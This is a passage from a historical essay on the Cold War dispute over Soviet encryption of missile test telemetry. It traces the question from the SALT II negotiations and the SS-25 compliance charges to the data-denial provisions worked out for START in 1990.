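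The two texts would have had nearly the same effect if the Soviet Union had not also asserted that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. Under that assertion, encrypting telemetry could never impede verification, so the condition after "provided" would never apply. The Soviet Union could accept the obligation and go on encrypting any telemetry it liked. Vance reported that Gromyko had neither withdrawn the assertion nor acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification. Vance intended to press for that acknowledgement.

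Vance did not record the Soviet reasoning in his telegram. At the talks, the Soviet Union was accepting limits on its missiles while asserting that the signals from those missiles had nothing to do with checking the limits. That assertion had been fairly accurate for SALT I, but it was much less plausible for SALT II.

On Saturday 23 December, Vance and Gromyko talked for three hours, mostly alone and without interpreters. Vance described the meeting in a second *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). He read Gromyko the paragraph of his instructions on encryption and told him that encryption as practised on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him. He confirmed that he accepted a modified version of the text and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee.

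Gromyko's silence let the Americans claim that they had stated their interpretation without objection, but it fell well short of the acknowledgement Vance had wanted the day before. Gromyko had not agreed that telemetry was relevant to verification, nor had he promised to stop encrypting the signals from reentry vehicles. If the Soviet Union later repeated the July practice, it could deny that it had ever accepted the American reading. Vance's account is the only record of the meeting that the State Department's historians found.

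In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American officer who had worked on the negotiations listed the bargain among the concessions that had turned him against SALT II and called it a "Catch 22". The phrase fits because the rule allowed encryption unless it hid something relevant, but the encryption kept the other side from seeing what was hidden.

The Geneva talks ended without a treaty, but telemetry was not the main reason. Vance reported that the atmosphere had soured since the previous day and that Gromyko had taken a new, tougher line on unarmed cruise missiles. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time." Time reported that some officials thought Brezhnev was angry about Carter's decision to establish normal relations with China, while others saw the new demands as a familiar Soviet bargaining tactic.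 Tass, the Soviet news agency, blamed the United States and accused it of seeking "supremacy in strategic armaments".

### Another encrypted test

While the ministers were negotiating, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 and again encrypted some of its telemetry. The best available date for the test is 21 December, the day the talks began. Burt and Kaiser both reported that date, four months apart, but both relied on officials. Robinson placed the test only in December, during the talks. In his cables of 22 and 23 December, Vance did not mention the new test and used only the July one as his example, perhaps because he did not yet know about the new one.

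In late January 1979, the administration told Moscow that the test had jeopardised the United States' ability to verify the planned treaty. According to Burt, the provision that Vance and Gromyko had discussed allowed the Soviet Union to encode data only if doing so would not hinder verification, but apparently did not specify which data were necessary for verification. American officials tried to remove the ambiguity by telling Moscow that repeating the kind of encryption used on 21 December would violate the treaty. By the end of the month, the Soviet Union had not replied.

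Vance had used the same method with Gromyko. Each time, the Americans described an actual test and said how the rule would apply to it. This let them avoid listing the measurements they needed, which would have revealed more about their interception. But the Soviet Union could leave the rule vague by not answering.

### The listening stations in Iran

While the administration was waiting for a reply, it lost some of its best listening stations to the revolution in Iran. These stations had monitored Soviet tests around the clock and picked up signals from early in the flight. The encrypted data came from the reentry vehicles, which the Americans observed mainly from the Pacific. Within about six months, the United States had therefore lost information from both ends of the flight, although only the encryption was a Soviet decision.

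The stations also gave warning of tests, which Daniel Graham, a retired general who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, said gave the United States time to direct other satellites towards a test or send aircraft from Alaska to observe the missile's arrival. In remarks that Robinson reported in April 1979, Graham argued that the alternatives were poor because mountains in the Caucasus would block the view from Turkey and no new satellite could fill the gap before the treaty was close to expiring. He called the administration's assurances about verification a "fraud". Graham was speaking to the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, which was preparing a campaign against the treaty, so his judgement that the loss was irreparable calls for some caution.

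As a stopgap, the administration planned to fly U-2s, high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, from Pakistan along the southern edge of the Soviet Union with new antennas. One American official told Robinson that these antennas were much less sensitive than those on the ground. The crews would also need to know well in advance that a test was coming, which was harder without the stations in Iran. Then the United States, following its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan because Pakistan was trying to acquire a uranium enrichment plant. The cutoff threatened to deprive the U-2s of their bases.

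When the Americans had many ways to watch a test, they could manage with some of the telemetry encrypted. After they lost the stations in Iran, they needed to get more out of the signals they could still receive. Senators who already doubted the treaty could ask why the United States was accepting any encryption at all.

### The recoverable capsule

In the same article, Robinson reported a way of withholding telemetry that a ban on encryption would not have stopped. American officials said that the Soviet Union was developing a recoverable data capsule, which they called a "tape bucket". The missile would record its measurements on tape instead of broadcasting them, so foreign listening posts would have no telemetry to intercept. After a stage finished burning, the missile would eject a capsule with the tape for that part of the flight, which would come down by parachute. The reentry vehicle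 would carry the recording of the final part and also land by parachute, in the target area.

The officials said that the Soviet Union might already have tested the system on an ICBM. Robinson wrote that the system could make SALT II impossible to verify and that the draft treaty did not specifically forbid it. Carter's advisers had already named encapsulation as one of the practices they wanted to ban in July 1977, almost two years before the article appeared.

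A capsule system also had a drawback for the testing side, because an exploding missile might destroy the tape and with it the record of the failure. Encryption let engineers receive data up to the moment of failure and still keep it secret. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to prefer encryption as long as its rivals tolerated it. A treaty that banned encryption but not capsules might push the Soviet Union towards a method that hid even more.

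An American weapons expert told Robinson that the Soviet Union had been working on the capsule "ever since it discovered" how dependent the United States was on interception. Robinson quotes no Soviet official in support of this. If the expert was right, American protests about encrypted telemetry hurt the United States, because each one confirmed that the Americans were using the telemetry, as the NSA had feared.

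### The test of April 1979

In April 1979, the Soviet Union again encrypted telemetry from the SS-18, in one or more tests like those of July and December. Conservative critics of SALT II learned of it and publicly questioned the administration. Kaiser reported the dispute at the end of May, less than three weeks before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty told him that the Soviet Union had once again taken advantage of a government too eager for an agreement. Administration officials called the disclosure "irresponsible leaking" and said the test took place before the two sides settled the encryption question later in April.

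The officials' account of the settlement also differed from their colleagues' account of the American position in January. They said that the Soviet Union had agreed not to encrypt telemetry relating to a new or modified missile. Because the SS-18 was an existing type, they said, the United States did not care whether the Soviet Union encrypted its signals "for the next 10 years". Yet Vance had told Gromyko that the July SS-18 test would impede verification, and in January the administration had cited the December test as an example of what the treaty would prohibit. The officials may have been playing down an awkward incident, or the government may have narrowed its demand to get an agreement.

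The narrower rule matched the treaty's purpose of limiting changes to missiles rather than opening every test to inspection. But it depended on the monitoring side being able to tell an existing missile from a modified one. The Senate aide asked how the United States could be sure a missile was old if the Soviet Union had encrypted some of the data that would reveal a change.

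## What did SALT II forbid, and did the Soviet Union break the rule?

SALT II let both states encrypt telemetry except where this impeded verification, but it did not list the measurements that verification required. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in June 1979 and within a few years was encrypting much of the telemetry from its new missiles. The Reagan administration called this a violation. Soviet officials denied violating the treaty and asked which data the Americans were missing, but the Americans refused to tell them.

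### The wording of the rule

SALT II, signed at Vienna, kept SALT I's ban on concealment almost unchanged. The third paragraph of Article XV forbade "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". As before, neither side had to change its current practices for building or overhauling weapons. Carter and Brezhnev also signed agreed statements and common understandings, which explained how to read particular articles.

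The First Common Understanding to paragraph 3 resolved a question that SALT I had left open by applying the ban on concealment to every provision of the treaty, "including provisions associated with testing". It also specifically forbade hiding the connection between a missile and its launcher during a test. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* later covered both that practice and encryption.

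The Second Common Understanding left each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information", including encryption, with one exception. Neither side could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information", for example by encrypting it, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty.

SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry, with an exception, so when the Americans objected to Soviet encryption, they had to show that the exception applied. The complete ban that Admiral Turner had wanted would not have required this.

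The treaty named encryption only as an example of denial, so the exception could also cover the recoverable data capsules that had worried American officials in April 1979. The permission didn't clearly protect capsules, since it covered methods of transmitting data and a capsule transmits nothing. But the sentence did not mention capsules, and a flat ban on them would have affected an American practice too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) reports that the United States had used capsules to recover measurements from reentry, when extreme heat made radio transmission impossible.

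The word "deliberate" meant that the testing side's purpose mattered. An agreed statement defined deliberate concealment measures as those carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification", which was nearly circular. A state could say that it had encrypted a channel to keep its missiles' accuracy secret, and that any effect on verification was accidental. The drafters had foreseen something like this, because Article XVII let the Standing Consultative Commission consider "unintended impeding of verification". The excuse would become less convincing if the encryption continued after the other side complained.

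The drafters did not specify how much encryption had to hinder verification before it "impedes" it. Losing one reading might make it impossible to estimate throw-weight, or it might only slow the analysts down. The exception also protected only data relevant to the treaty's provisions. Each side could encrypt evidence of a missile's accuracy or reliability, because SALT II did not limit those. A state would find it harder to justify hiding telemetry about launch-weight, throw-weight, the weight of reentry vehicles or the number of release manoeuvres, all of which the treaty limited.

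SALT II did not list the data it protected, so the testing side was the first to judge what it could encrypt. Its engineers chose the channels before the launch, and the monitoring side found out when it recorded the signal. The Federation quotes a staff report on the treaty that acknowledged there were "no agreed criteria" for deciding when a denial of telemetry could impede verification.

A government that objected could go to the Standing Consultative Commission, but the commission could not impose a ruling. Its members represented the two governments, which had agreed to "consider" questions of compliance and to supply information "on a voluntary basis". *SALT II*, a paper in the CIA's files that defended the idea of adequate verification, noted that an agreement between sovereign powers has "no impartial judge with compulsory jurisdiction".

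### One channel out of fifty

The official who told Robinson in 1979 that a missile test involved about 50 channels gave fuel flow as an example of a reading the United States could not do without. Fuel flow is needed to calculate the missile's weight, as in the earlier example. Just before its engine stops, the missile is burning 200 kilograms of propellant a second and expelling it at 2,500 metres per second, and its accelerometer reads 50 m/s². These figures give a weight of 10,000 kilograms, made up of 6,000 for the empty stage and 4,000 for the throw-weight.

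Suppose the testing side encrypts the fuel-flow channel and leaves the other 49 open. Analysts can still extend the acceleration curve, which tells them that the missile weighs the same as the propellant it burns in 50 seconds. But they no longer know how fast it burns propellant. If they can only narrow the rate to between 180 and 220 kilograms per second, the missile weighs between 9,000 and 11,000 kilograms, and its throw-weight is between 3,000 and 5,000 kilograms. Encrypting two percent of the channels has made the throw-weight uncertain by 25 percent in either direction, five times the treaty's five percent margin for a new type of missile.

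The same encryption might hardly affect verification in another test. If the tank-level readings were open and the analysts knew the diameter of the tanks, they could work out the flow from how fast the level fell. They might also know the engine from earlier flights. So whether an encrypted channel impeded verification depended on what else the monitoring side could collect and how well its analysts could use it. Both were among that side's most closely guarded secrets.

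The Soviet Union could truthfully say that no provision of the treaty limited fuel flow. To answer in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Americans would have had to explain that they used fuel flow to calculate throw-weight and that neither their radars nor the unencrypted channels could replace it. The Soviet Union would then have learned what American analysts could do with its signals and where their other sources fell short, and could have used this to hide a forbidden change more effectively. If the Americans kept quiet, the Soviet Union could go on saying that it was not impeding verification.

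Edward Rowny, the general whose memoirs call the bargain over encryption a "Catch 22", describes a slightly different problem in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview. He recalls that the Soviet negotiators promised not to encrypt information covered by the agreement's provisions, but then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions. Rowny thought this made the promise meaningless. That was too harsh a judgment of the treaty as signed, because its provisions covered throw-weight and the other characteristics the Americans most wanted to measure. However, the treaty did not link those characteristics to particular telemetry channels.

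A list of channels would have supplied that link, but both sides made one hard to agree on. The Federation notes that the Americans were also reluctant to discuss telemetry in detail, and that when they tried to set definite restrictions, the Soviet side suspected them of seeking military secrets under the guise of verification.

### The Carter administration's defence

Paul Warnke and Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at different times, accepted the ambiguity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Warnke and other negotiators reasoned that telemetry was only one of several ways to check compliance, and that the United States would quickly notice if the Soviet Union encrypted something important. The Americans could then raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side could still protect data unrelated to the treaty. This suited the United States, which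 had encrypted telemetry from a single-warhead ICBM and some shorter-range missiles, as well as data on the performance of a missile-defence radar.

Some Soviet statements also supported the administration's reading. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had accepted a note from Vance saying that the treaty should ban any encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21". According to the American government, the Soviet side went further at the Vienna summit in June 1979, saying there must be no encryption of information "involving parameters covered by the Treaty".

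This was closer to the acknowledgement that Vance had failed to get from Gromyko in December, and it makes it hard to argue that the Soviet Union thought it could hide a missile's throw-weight. But a government can accept a diplomatic note without agreeing with it, and the Vienna statement still left each side to decide which channels involved throw-weight. One administration official told Robinson that the United States was assuming the encrypted channels would not prevent verification. The Americans would learn whether this was right only after the tests had begun.

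The Senate's intelligence committee did its own study and concluded in its *Principal Findings* (1979) that the treaty would, on balance, make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. The committee had high or fairly high confidence that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits. It was less sure about the limits on weapons' characteristics, and said that a few provisions could be monitored only with low confidence.

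The committee also noted that the treaty permitted some measures "short of 'deliberate concealment'" that could hamper monitoring, and it predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit any ambiguity as far as it could. It explained that the drafting was vague because the negotiators had made trade-offs and both governments wanted to keep some freedom to develop weapons. Under SALT I, however, the United States had stopped an expansion of Soviet concealment by pressing the matter vigorously in the Standing Consultative Commission. The committee thought the Commission would matter even more under SALT II.

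Some opponents of the treaty accepted that it could be verified. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reports that Barry Goldwater, the committee's vice chairman, reviewed a 14-volume study and found the treaty adequately verifiable, but still planned to vote against it.

The negotiators' defence depended on their expectation that both governments would value the treaty enough to settle disputes about it in private. But the Senate never voted on the treaty, and in 1981 the Reagan administration made clear that it did not intend to ratify it. When officials noticed that Soviet encryption was increasing, they reportedly hesitated for months to raise it in the Commission, because doing so might lend legitimacy to a treaty they disliked. They first pressed the matter in 1983. By then the Soviet Union had spent about two years encrypting significant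 portions of the test data from two new ICBMs and a new submarine missile.

### The SS-25

One of two Soviet ICBMs became the main test of the encryption rule. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union one new light ICBM, which it declared to be the SS-24. That missile carried ten warheads and first flew in late October 1982 from Plesetsk in northern Russia. On 8 February 1983, the Soviet Union tested a different missile from the same range. It carried a single warhead, and American analysts identified it as a three-stage, solid-fuelled missile that could be launched from a mobile vehicle. They called it the SS-X-25, with the X marking it as experimental.

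When the Americans asked about the SS-25, Soviet officials said it was a modernised SS-13, an ICBM from the 1960s. The two missiles had the same number of stages and both burned solid fuel, so the SS-25 passed two of the treaty's tests for an existing type. To pass the remaining test, its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight each had to be within five percent of the SS-13's. American officials said privately in early 1983 that the missiles differed substantially in size and throw-weight.

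The Americans knew too little about the SS-13 to prove this. The Soviet Union had first tested it in 1965, before the United States had satellites that could collect telemetry from high orbit. According to the Federation, the missile had trouble with its guidance and motor, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60. The United States never obtained complete data on the missile's launch-weight or throw-weight. When American officials complained that the SS-25 had a much greater throw-weight than the SS-13, Soviet officials replied that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's.

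Uncertainty about both missiles could leave even a large estimated difference inconclusive. Suppose analysts put the older missile's throw-weight at 500 kilograms and the SS-25's at 600, a difference of 20 percent (the numbers are invented). If each estimate could be wrong by ten percent, the true figures might be 550 kilograms for the older missile and 540 for the SS-25, which would make the SS-25 a legal modernisation. Readable telemetry from the SS-25 would have reduced the uncertainty about its throw-weight, but only old records or Soviet help could have done the same for the older missile.

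The Soviet Union may have planned to exploit this gap. After the negotiators had agreed on the five percent rule, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed that the rule restrict only increases in size. American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union wanted to be free to build smaller missiles, including a single-warhead replacement for an older type. The final treaty also limited decreases, with exceptions for missiles that flew with fewer reentry vehicles or decoys. The Federation suggests that the Soviet Union found its loophole in the "all-but-forgotten" SS-13 instead. The Federation blames the American negotiators for not specifying which old missiles the Soviet Union could modernise, even though they had banned the SS-16 by name.

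### The weight of the reentry vehicle

A separate rule applied to existing missiles that carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it. The reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The drafters wanted to stop a state from deploying a missile with one light warhead and much spare capacity, then quickly adding more warheads. On most Soviet and American missiles, the reentry vehicles already made up about half the throw-weight, and the aiming device, its fuel and the guidance system were most of the rest.

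The Federation reports that American intelligence put the SS-25's reentry vehicle at between 40 and 50 percent of its throw-weight. Soviet officials insisted the figure was above 50 percent. They implied the missile had flown with a light package of instruments instead of its normal reentry vehicle. The Soviet Union had flown the missile only four or five times by early 1984, which the Federation considered too few to judge this explanation.

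The Americans argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II whether it was a new missile or a modernised SS-13. If it was new, it was a second new type, which the treaty forbade. If it was a modernised SS-13, its reentry vehicle was too light under a rule that did not apply to new types.

The Soviet Union had other legal arguments. SALT II applied a looser weight rule to missiles without an aiming device, such as the SS-13. Some American officials thought the Soviet Union might try to claim this rule for the SS-25, even though that missile had one. Some analysts also pointed out that the treaty fixed the dimensions of a new type only after its twenty-fifth test or its last test before deployment, so the SS-25 might have passed for a variant of the SS-24. But the Soviet Union could not easily claim that while maintaining that the missile was an SS-13.

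### How much the Soviet Union encrypted

The United States classified its figures for Soviet encryption, and the figures that became public varied widely. The Federation cites reports of between 30 and 98 percent encryption on the new missiles. A list of alleged violations printed in the Congressional Record includes "almost total encryption (95 to 100%)" on several missiles. That figure may be unreliable because the member of Congress who submitted the list was campaigning against Soviet conduct under SALT.

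The percentage of telemetry encrypted is a poor measure of the harm to verification, as the fuel-flow example shows. It would matter a good deal if the few open channels included acceleration and fuel flow. Still, when nearly everything is encrypted, analysts have little from which to reconstruct a missing reading, and it becomes less plausible that the testing side is protecting only its secrets about accuracy.

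The Americans lost some information for reasons unrelated to encryption. Their surveillance ships in the Bering Sea, near where the missiles came down, were reportedly not operating during at least one test of the SS-25.

### The American findings

In March 1983, after officials reviewed the evidence on the new missile, Reagan acknowledged that it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence that a treaty has been violated". Ten months later, the White House (1984) sent Congress a report on seven matters of Soviet compliance. The report found that Soviet encryption was a violation and called the encryption on new missiles "deliberate impeding of verification". It called the SS-25 only a "probable violation" of the limit on new types, because the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". Its assessment of the reentry vehicle relied on "the one test for which data are available".

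The administration was therefore more certain about the encryption than about the missile. A listening post can establish that a signal is encrypted without being able to read it, and the administration could treat its uncertainty about the SS-25 as evidence that encryption impeded verification. But that uncertainty also came from the missing data on the SS-13. Even if the Soviet Union had encrypted nothing, the Americans would still have lacked a reliable SS-13 figure to compare with the SS-25.

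The legal position was also weak. According to the report, until 1981 both states had a duty under international law not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. This duty ended once the United States had made clear that it would not ratify, and after that there was only each government's statement that it would respect the treaty as long as the other did. The White House therefore called encryption before 1981 a breach of a legal obligation and later encryption a breach of a "political commitment". Most of the disputed encryption seems to date from the later period.

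A year later, Reagan concluded that the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type, citing "convincing evidence gathered from two years of Soviet testing" in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive dated 6 February. He also confirmed the earlier finding on encryption and noted that the practice had continued despite American requests to correct it. The White House (1985) had given Congress the main conclusions five days earlier.

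This change weakens the claim that encryption had made the treaty impossible to verify. If the Americans could reach a firm conclusion after two years about a missile with heavily encrypted telemetry, they must have learned a good deal from other sources. The change does not refute the narrower charge that encryption impeded verification, which the rule also forbade. Needing two years to identify a missile is some reason to think that it did. Reagan's advisers apparently thought the wider problem needed more study, because the directive called for an urgent analysis of the denial of data required for monitoring.

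### The Soviet replies

In 1983, Soviet officials told the Americans that Soviet encryption did not impede verification of SALT II. Gertz (1985) reports another response in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, a newspaper article based on a secret American report of 1984. When the Americans asked in the Standing Consultative Commission why the Soviet Union had concealed data from an SS-25 test, an unnamed Soviet commissioner denied that it had. He then said that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with a treaty that had never been ratified.

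The American government treated the commitment after 1981 as political rather than legal, which partly supports the commissioner. But the Soviet Union had told the United States that it would abide by the treaty. It could hardly use the treaty to justify the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation and then treat the encryption rule as optional.

Soviet spokesmen were more dismissive in public. In December 1985, the press published details of another American compliance report, which contained nine allegations. The news agency Tass called it part of a new "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

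Accounts of one Soviet reply differ. The Federation's sources said the Soviet Union offered to discuss the subject if the United States said which channels it needed for verification. The Americans answered that the Soviet Union already knew, so there was nothing to discuss. Gertz reported that a Soviet official asked the Americans to identify the information they could not pick up, and that they refused because an answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment.

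These are different requests, and the American refusal is easier to defend in Gertz's version. Any country that builds missiles knows that acceleration and fuel flow reveal a missile's weight, so the United States could, in principle, have named the measurements it needed without giving much away, as long as it did not say which ones it lacked. The Soviet Union probably did not know which signals American receivers could pick up, or how much the radars could make up for those they missed.

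The Federation urged them to do this. It argued that if the Soviet Union was already encrypting a channel, admitting that the channel mattered would do little further harm to American intelligence. If the Soviet Union then refused to open the channel, it would find it harder to claim good faith.

However, the Soviet Union could have taken a list of necessary channels as permission to encrypt all the others. The Americans might later have discovered that they needed one of those other channels for a missile with an unfamiliar engine. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was also worried about deception. He told Gertz that the Soviet Union was bound to learn something about American collection systems, and asked how the United States could check whether it was using a channel "to pass information to you". Knowing more precisely which readings the Americans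 relied on would have helped the Soviet Union choose which ones to falsify.

According to the NRO memorandum, the question came up again in November 1990, during the START negotiations, when American officials asked the intelligence agencies what would happen if the United States did define parameters for Soviet telemetry.

### Whether the encryption broke the rule

The two sides of the American debate disagreed less about encryption than their language suggests. The Federation, a leading critic of Reagan's compliance reports, said that there was "much less than meets the eye" in the charges. Yet it concluded that the United States was "probably justified" in claiming that the Soviet Union had violated the rule on encryption. It cautioned that the Soviet Union might honestly disagree, because the treaty never established when a loss of telemetry impeded verification.

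The Federation and the administration disagreed about how much the encryption had impeded verification. The Federation described telemetry as a "secondary, redundant information source" that backed up a large network of radars, satellites, ships and aircraft. In the secret report that Gertz obtained, the administration said there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for the SS-24, the SS-25 and the new submarine missile. The administration had access to intelligence that the Federation lacked, but it was also building a case against the Soviet Union.

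The two claims are easier to reconcile limit by limit. The Federation was right about the limits on numbers, because satellites could count silos and submarines whether or not the Soviet Union encrypted its tests. But it acknowledged that telemetry was important for the weights of missiles and reentry vehicles. The rule covered all of the treaty's provisions, including those with little military importance. On that reading, extensive encryption of a new missile's telemetry very probably broke the rule, at least once the Soviet Union continued after the United States had complained.

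The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* argued more simply that encryption interfered with American national technical means, and that another paragraph of Article XV prohibited such interference outright. This is hard to reconcile with the Second Common Understanding. If all encryption counted as interference, the drafters would have had no reason to say that each side was free to use it.

The case against the SS-25 was weaker on the evidence available in early 1984. The Federation thought a 1983 missile probably differed significantly from one designed in the 1960s, and said that from the American point of view the Soviet Union had broken the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter. But it would not call the missile a violation without proof that it exceeded the five percent margin. A year later, the administration said it had convincing evidence, but the public findings omitted the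 measurements outsiders needed to check this.

### Whether it mattered militarily

The Federation argued that even a proven violation would have made little difference to American security. The SS-25 carried one warhead on a mobile launcher, so it was harder to destroy in a first strike and less threatening than a large missile with ten warheads. The Scowcroft Commission, a panel that advised Reagan on nuclear forces, favoured such missiles, and the United States was planning a similar one, the Midgetman. The Federation also doubted that the Soviet Union could fit even one extra warhead on the SS-25, since the reentry vehicle already took up at least 40 percent of the throw-weight. The treaty allowed improvements in accuracy, which the Federation thought mattered much more than cheating on a reentry vehicle's weight.

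The administration disagreed, and it gave some of its reasons in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which it circulated in February 1987. By then the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25, and the directive said these "illegal additions" increased Soviet strategic capability. Officials also expected the Soviet Union to test a new version of the SS-25 within three years, possibly with an option for several independently aimed reentry vehicles. The rule on reentry vehicle weight had been meant to prevent this kind of expansion, though the forecast was for a new version, not extra warheads on the existing missile.

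The directive also said that Soviet concealment undermined "the political confidence necessary for concluding new treaties", which was a reason to take encryption seriously regardless of any missile's weight. This reflects the administration's demand for "effective" verification. The Federation was closer to the older standard of "adequate" verification, so much of their dispute would have remained even if they had agreed on every measurement.

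The Federation also warned that reacting too strongly could be risky, because Soviet factories were better placed than American ones to produce new missiles if the limits collapsed. It wanted the administration to seek a complete ban on withholding telemetry, by encryption or any other method, while preserving the existing treaty.

### The end of SALT II

Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some hard-liners in Washington seemed to hope a tough compliance report would lead the administration to stop abiding by SALT. Reagan did not do so at first. In June 1985, he said that the United States would continue its restraint and give the Soviet Union more time to correct its behaviour, and he asked the Pentagon for a list of possible responses by November.

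On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and Reagan called it a "flawed" treaty that the Soviet Union had violated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the SS-25, an excess of Soviet missile launchers and bombers, and the encryption of telemetry among the violations he cited. The White House directive gives the continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason for the decision.

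The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session in July at the Soviet Union's request. The American delegation said that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. It invited the Soviet Union to join a new arrangement of mutual restraint, but the Soviet Union responded negatively.

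On 28 November 1986, the US Air Force deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles, taking the United States past SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed reentry vehicles. The administration then dropped SALT II from its main compliance findings. It noted in the directive that Soviet encryption still made missile programmes hard to monitor.

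## How did START get both sides to hand over their test data?

Under SALT II, each side could encrypt its telemetry unless encryption impeded verification, but the two governments never agreed on when it did. START instead required the testing side to broadcast everything its missile measured, in readable form, unless the treaty made an exception. The Soviet Union had accepted the end of encryption by December 1990. Eduard Shevardnadze wrote in *Letter From Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze to Secretary of State Baker* that both sides would keep their existing ways of transmitting telemetry for three years and "of course" would not encrypt it.

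By then the negotiators were arguing about other ways of withholding test data, a subject they called "data denial". They still had to settle how strong the signals should be, what each side would hand over after a test, and how many tests it could exempt.

### The one-watt proposal

In autumn 1990, American officials were considering a rule that missiles must transmit telemetry with at least one watt of power. The NRO, which ran the listening satellites, feared that this would let Soviet signals become fainter. If a missile transmitted at ten watts and its successor at one, a satellite at the same distance would receive a tenth of the power and need an antenna with ten times the area to collect as much signal. An NRO staff note gave "the avoidance of future cost growth" as one reason to oppose the rule.

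In *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990), Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), asked the head of the CIA to press for two other provisions. The first would hold both sides to their "current practices" on the power and other characteristics of the signal. The second would have them exchange telemetry data, in case a later change made interception harder. The NRO thus saw the exchange as a backup for its satellites.

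Faga also expected trouble in the Senate. Its intelligence committee already doubted that the United States could monitor START. The NRO wanted to close a programme, whose name censors have removed, but the committee was insisting that the NRO keep it until the monitoring question was settled.

The phrase "current practices" also avoided revealing what American receivers could pick up, which a list of frequencies and power levels might have done. In late November, White House staff nevertheless asked which parameters the intelligence agencies would want if the United States had to specify them. According to the NRO, Admiral Studeman, the NSA's director, favoured negotiating detailed parameters at the outset. His agency had opposed discussing specifics in the 1970s. The NRO supplied some parameters but still preferred a general duty to transmit in a way "sufficient" for the other side to monitor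 the treaty. "Sufficient" alone would have been as open to dispute as SALT II's "impedes", so the NRO proposed to define it by current practices. Each side could then compare a new signal with its recordings of old ones.

Richard Burt, who had reported on the encryption dispute as a journalist in 1979, was now the chief American negotiator in Geneva. In *December Ministerial*, he told Baker that data denial was perhaps the most crucial of more than thirty issues that needed decisions from senior officials in Washington. He thought it was the only open issue on which a bad outcome could put ratification at risk. He had recently seen the outlines of a deal, but now feared that technical experts in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would make one impossible. He also worried that war in the Persian Gulf or turmoil inside the Soviet Union would soon end the chance of any treaty.

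### What the Americans wanted to withhold

The United States had test data of its own to protect. In *Data Denial in START*, Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, set out a position that senior officials had developed at a meeting on 6 December. Each side would hand over a tape of all the telemetry from every test, with the information needed to convert the recording into physical measurements, but could withhold that information for measurements made inside the reentry vehicle.

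The officials also wanted an exception for embarrassing failures. If a test exposed a serious, unexpected fault, the testing side could withhold the information needed to interpret the relevant part of the record. It would have to explain why, and could withhold it on only a few flights each year. The paper ruled out using the exception to hide new developments. The Americans had refused for more than a decade to tell the Soviet Union which measurements they needed, but the paper listed data that a side could never withhold: acceleration, stage separation, commands to release reentry vehicles, and the releases themselves.

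Scowcroft's colleagues had not decided how to separate a reentry vehicle's data from the missile's. A reentry vehicle rides on the missile for most of the powered flight, and its instruments may be transmitting throughout. If the testing side could withhold the key to those signals from launch onwards, it might conceal engine readings by sending them through the reentry vehicle. Scowcroft asked for studies of two solutions, which were to start the exemption for the reentry vehicle's data only when it separated, or to limit how much data counted as "RV data" before separation.

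The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had a separate concern about rockets that launch satellites. Some were converted missiles, and American space policy favoured encrypting telemetry from launches. The NRO recommended exempting at least the telemetry a satellite sent after leaving the final stage, although it acknowledged that a broader exemption might help the Soviet Union develop weapons covertly. START exempted an object only once it was in orbit or travelling fast enough to escape the Earth, which was later than the NRO had asked.

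### The December package

Baker and Shevardnadze met in Houston and Washington from 7 to 12 December 1990. According to the State Department's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990*, historians found no memoranda of their conversations about START, but the paper the Americans handed over survives in *Telegram From the Department of State* (1990). The paper followed Scowcroft's plan and added numbers for the acceleration profile, which later appeared in the treaty. It also proposed freezing transmission practices for existing missiles for five years, though the Americans told the Soviets that three years would be enough. If the two sides had not agreed on permanent rules by then, each could adopt the other's practices.

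In a letter in late December, Shevardnadze called this a "sufficiently simple and clear agreement". But the Americans wanted to freeze the practices in use on 1 December 1990, while he referred to those in use when the treaty entered into force. START did not enter into force until December 1994, so his version would have let either side weaken its signals for four years and then keep them weak. Shevardnadze asked Baker not to let "purely technical" aspects of telemetry delay the treaty, and suggested leaving them to experts.

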